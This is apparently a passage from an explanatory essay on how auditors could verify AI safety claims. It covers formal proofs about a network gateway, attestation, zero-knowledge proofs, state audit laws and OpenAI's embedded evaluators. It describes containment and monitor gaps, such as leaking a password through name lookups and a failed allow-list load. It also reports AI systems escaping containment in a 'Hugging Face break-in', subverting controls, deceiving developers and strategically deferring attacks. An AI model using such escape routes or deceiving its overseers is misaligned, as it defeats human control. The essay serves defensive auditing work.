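A general-purpose assistant is much harder to fit into this scheme, because its developer doesn't know what question it will answer. One person might ask it to edit a letter, and another how much medicine to give a child. Its influence depends on whether the user checks the answer, and the consequence of a mistake depends on what the user does next. The developer can't know either in advance. Assuming the worst about both would put the assistant in the highest risk class for every task, and nobody has a validated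 model of everything its users might do. "Is the assistant safe?" is the same kind of question that the FDA rejects as too broad for a metal implant.

According to slides from the NIBIB, a US biomedical research institute, a manufacturer that can't collect enough evidence under V&V 40 may need to redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and so the evidence required. For an AI assistant, this would mean accepting it only for particular jobs. A hospital might accept it for drafting discharge letters that a doctor then reads, and give it no means of sending letters or ordering drugs. The hospital would then need to know how often a letter still contains a serious mistake after the doctor has read it, which it can measure. The restriction has to be technical, because terms of service won't stop a tired doctor from asking the assistant about a dose.

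An auditor could also define the context of use by what the system can do instead of what people ask it to do. If every payment by an AI agent has to go through a program that enforces a budget, a proof about that program covers the agent's payments in every task, including tasks nobody anticipated. This seems better for systems with open-ended uses, but it works only for harms that pass through a channel someone controls. Bad medical advice harms people through text, and a filter that blocked all harmful text would need a definition of harm that nobody has.

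Restricting use also has a downside. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) argues that the risk of relying on a complex model should be weighed against its benefits and against the risk of existing practice, which is never zero. Its example is a machine-learning model that classifies X-ray images of welds. If human inspectors miss 5% of cracked welds and the model misses 3%, rejecting the model leaves more cracked welds in service, other things being equal. This comparison also needs a stated use, because the use determines what the model replaces. For welds, the alternative is human inspection with a known miss rate, but a general-purpose assistant may replace a doctor's advice for one user, a web search for another and nothing at all for a third.

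People will also use an AI system for tasks that nobody assessed. EU rules require manufacturers of automated vehicles to report certain occurrences in service. An AI developer could similarly check samples of real use for tasks outside the accepted context. If the hospital's doctors start asking the letter-writing assistant to calculate doses, its record with letters is not evidence that it calculates doses correctly.

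## What could an auditor of an AI system check today?

Formal audits today are most practical for the software around an AI model, such as the program that controls an agent's network access. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network addresses, with a monitored gateway for any access an agent needs.

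If a developer claims that its gateway never forwards a request to an address outside the list, and supplies a proof, the auditor has five things to check.

| Check | Question for the gateway | Can she do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule says what people intended | Does it cover every way of sending data out? | Partly. She can find gaps but can't show that none remain |
| The model is valid for this use | Does the network behave as the proof assumes? | Partly, through tests and attacks |
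| The certificate is correct | Does the proof establish the rule in the model? | Yes |
| The verified system is the deployed one | Is this the program that is running? | Yes for a small program on suitable hardware |
| The assumptions still hold after updates | What has changed since the proof? | Yes for the program, only partly for its surroundings |

### Why the certificate is the easy part

A proof about the gateway could use an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true at every step. Here it might be "every request waiting to go out has an address on the list". The checker confirms that the invariant holds when the program starts, that each instruction preserves it, and that it implies the rule. For a program with 200 instructions, that is 202 small checks. If the invariant is wrong, at least one check fails, regardless of who proposed the invariant.

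Because the certificate is this easy to check, the auditor's effort shifts to the rule and the assumptions, as Ammann expects in the 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme. The checker can't help with those, because it accepts any valid proof, even a worthless one. Suppose one assumption is that the list never changes while an agent is running, and another is that an administrator adds an address during every run. No run satisfies both, so the proof covers no runs. The auditor can catch this by asking for one example run that meets every assumption.

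A bad definition is harder to spot. If the list fails to load, the gateway might treat every address as permitted. If the proof defines "on the list" as "whatever the gateway treats as permitted", the theorem is still true even when that failure gives the agent access to the whole internet.

### Checking the rule and the model

The auditor can test the rule by collecting events that everyone agrees are breaches and checking whether the rule forbids each one. For example, an agent could leak a stolen password through a name lookup. Before a computer contacts a website, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address. If the agent looked up a name that contained the password, whoever runs the name server for that site would receive the password. The rule as written would allow this because the gateway would not have forwarded any request.

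The tools ARIA is funding may reveal more such cases, but a rule that forbids all 20 breaches on a list may still allow one that is not on it.

The auditor can test the model of the network by trying to break out of the network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The US agencies also suggest placing *canaries*, such as a fake password stored where no permitted task would take an agent. If anyone uses the password, an agent has probably reached a place that should be unreachable according to the model.

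If an AI system escapes, that proves the model of the world is wrong. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the next AI system may be better at escaping. The auditor should therefore repeat the attacks with each more capable system.

### Is the verified program the one that is running?

A proof about one version of the gateway is no use if the server runs another. Ammann notes that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. For ordinary software, *remote attestation* can supply much of that reason:

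1. The auditor builds the program from the verified source code and computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the program does.
2. She sends the server a random number.
3. A security chip in the server signs that number together with the hash of the program it has loaded.
4. She checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old reply. The hash must cover the list of addresses and the settings as well as the code. Even then, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A matching hash also doesn't show that all traffic passes through this server, because an engineer could have connected the agent's machine to the internet by a second route.

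An AI agent is harder to match than a gateway because, although the auditor can take a hash of its weights, its behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and stored notes, some of which change during every task. Ammann says existing methods need further work before they suit such problems. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked protected hardware for AI components fourth in importance among areas needing progress, auditing protocols seventh and formal verification of security properties ninth.

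Updates to the gateway are fairly easy to handle because any change alters its hash, so the server can refuse to run a version that has no certificate of its own. Changes elsewhere may go unnoticed. If a permitted website adds a feature that forwards messages, agents gain a way out, but the gateway's hash and proof stay the same. The auditor could require the developer to recheck every permitted site on a fixed schedule, though a site can change the day after a check.

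### Proofs between parties who don't trust each other

A developer may refuse to show its code or weights to an auditor who doesn't trust its description of them. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true.

In the classic example of a zero-knowledge proof, a prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She randomly swaps the colours (all the red countries might become blue, for instance) and covers every country. The auditor picks one border, and she uncovers the countries on either side. If the colouring is valid, he always sees two different colours. He learns nothing more, because she swaps the colours again before each round.

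If she has no valid colouring, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, he has at least a 1% chance of finding it in each round, so her chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The method works for any statement that has a short checkable proof, because a computer can translate the statement into a colouring problem of this kind. Modern versions replace the rounds with a single file.

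An AI developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights, which doesn't reveal them, and attach to each answer a proof that the network with those weights produced it. An auditor who had tested that network could then confirm that customers' answers came from the same one. Producing these proofs takes far more computation than running the network, which makes them expensive for large models.

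Such a proof shows which network gave the answer, but not that the answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) train a model to convince a fixed verifier that each of its answers is correct. One of their test problems is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

Suppose the model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36. It can prove this by also providing the equation 12 = 1 × 84 − 2 × 36. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 12 divides both numbers. By the equation, any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide 12, so no common divisor can be larger. If the model had answered 6, no such equation would exist.

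The model may sometimes fail to prove a correct answer, but no model can make the verifier accept a wrong one, except perhaps with a small probability if the verifier uses random choices. The developer can also retrain the model as often as it likes without changing the verifier.

The method needs a verifier that can recognise a correct answer. One exists for common divisors, but nobody has one for "this medical advice is safe". The proof also doesn't establish that the input is accurate. If a camera does not capture a worker, the warehouse vehicle could prove that it processed the image correctly and still hit him.

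### What laws ask auditors to examine

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The law, SB 315, covers every company that trains AI models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an auditor must assess each year from 2028 whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance. The audit report must explain every deviation.

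The developer must also publish a safety framework. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) lists what the framework must describe, including the developer's catastrophic-risk thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity and incident response. The list doesn't include a formal specification or a validated world-state model. If a developer wrote a threshold as a formal rule, the auditor could check it exactly, but the rule might still be lax because the developer sets its own thresholds.

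TechNet, an industry group, objected that without national standards auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). The concern is reasonable for parts of the law. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical incident is exact, but deciding whether an incident has occurred can take judgement. For example, one kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

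Other rules also leave the method of proof open. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that this does not require them to have an audit. As introduced in 2025, two California bills dealt with auditors. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify developers.

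The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised methods, including adversarial testing. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model's source code. Neither provision mentions a formal specification or a world-state model.

In September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". That description is broad enough to include either a proof about a gateway or an interview.

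### Which safety claims could become formal rules?

Some AI developers now write safety cases, as makers of automated vehicles must under the UN's new rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

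The guidelines contain several claims that an auditor could turn into formal rules. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes most of the claims in the table. The ban on internet access comes from OpenAI's November account of its practices, and the claim about subversion comes from an outside assessment that began the same month.

| Claim | Could it be a formal rule? |
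|---|---|
| Training runs have no live internet access | Yes, in a model of the network |
| Nobody can alter an agent's stored transcript | Yes, in a model of the storage system |
| Automated graders can't see the AI model's step-by-step reasoning | Yes, by comparing two runs |
| A run pauses if nobody responds to a priority alert in time | Yes, once someone sets the deadline |
| Monitors catch most known kinds of misaligned action | Yes, as a probability that the auditor estimates by testing |
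| Training did not encourage the AI model to subvert its controls | No |
| The risk from misalignment is low | No |

The grader rule requires that the grader receive the same input for any two runs with the same actions and answers, even if their reasoning differs. This is similar to requiring that a published report not depend on a secret. A program can guarantee that the rule holds by deleting the reasoning before grading. But if the AI model repeats its reasoning in its final answer, the grader will still see it, and this doesn't break the rule.

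If the alert rule sets a ten-minute deadline and an agent takes one action per second, the agent can take 600 actions before the run pauses. The proof would not show that any of them were harmless, or that the monitor would raise an alert at all.

An auditor can test the monitor by planting examples of a known kind of misbehaviour. If it flags all 59 of 59 independent examples, she can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such cases. The test doesn't measure how well the monitor would catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

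"The risk from misalignment is low" can't become a formal rule because nobody has a state predicate for misalignment, or a model that predicts when an AI system will act on it. A developer can define a related event, such as "the agent sent a request that the gateway blocked". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wants attempts to count as incidents even if safeguards stop them or the AI system strategically abandons them. The blocked request would count under both definitions, but if an agent planned an attack and decided to wait, that would count only under thezvi's, and an auditor would find no record of it in the gateway's log.

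He also doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He seems right, because most of the claims that can be stated exactly are about containment. Those claims are still worth checking exactly, because containment failed in the Hugging Face break-in.

An auditor can also partly check some of the management rules. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second team member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. A program can block a run until the dissent exists and every reviewer has signed, but it can't determine whether the dissent is good.

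### How much access does an auditor get?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. *White-box* access to the model's weights and internal activity lets them search for failures more efficiently and study what causes them. *Outside-the-box* access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results lets them examine how the developer built the system.

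Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026.

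The agreements that OpenAI announced in November with Apollo and three other organisations provide less. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will work within OpenAI, investigating whether its models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

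Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

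According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Any auditor should insist on at least this right, so that readers know where evidence is missing.

He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require an audit that checks roughly this. According to Wilson Sonsini, its auditors will have a right to all the unredacted materials they reasonably need. But an audit of compliance and internal controls doesn't have to involve testing a model, so an auditor could satisfy the law without doing the work that Apollo and METR do now.

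More access also creates more material than people can read. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An unreliable agent can safely search for a proof because the checker will reject a bad one, but no such checker exists for an agent's summary of what other agents were trying to do.

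Checking a proof about the gateway would require much less access. OpenAI could give an auditor the rule, the certificate and a signed hash, and she could check them from her own office. But she would need to talk freely to the engineers who built the network to find out whether agents have another way out of it.
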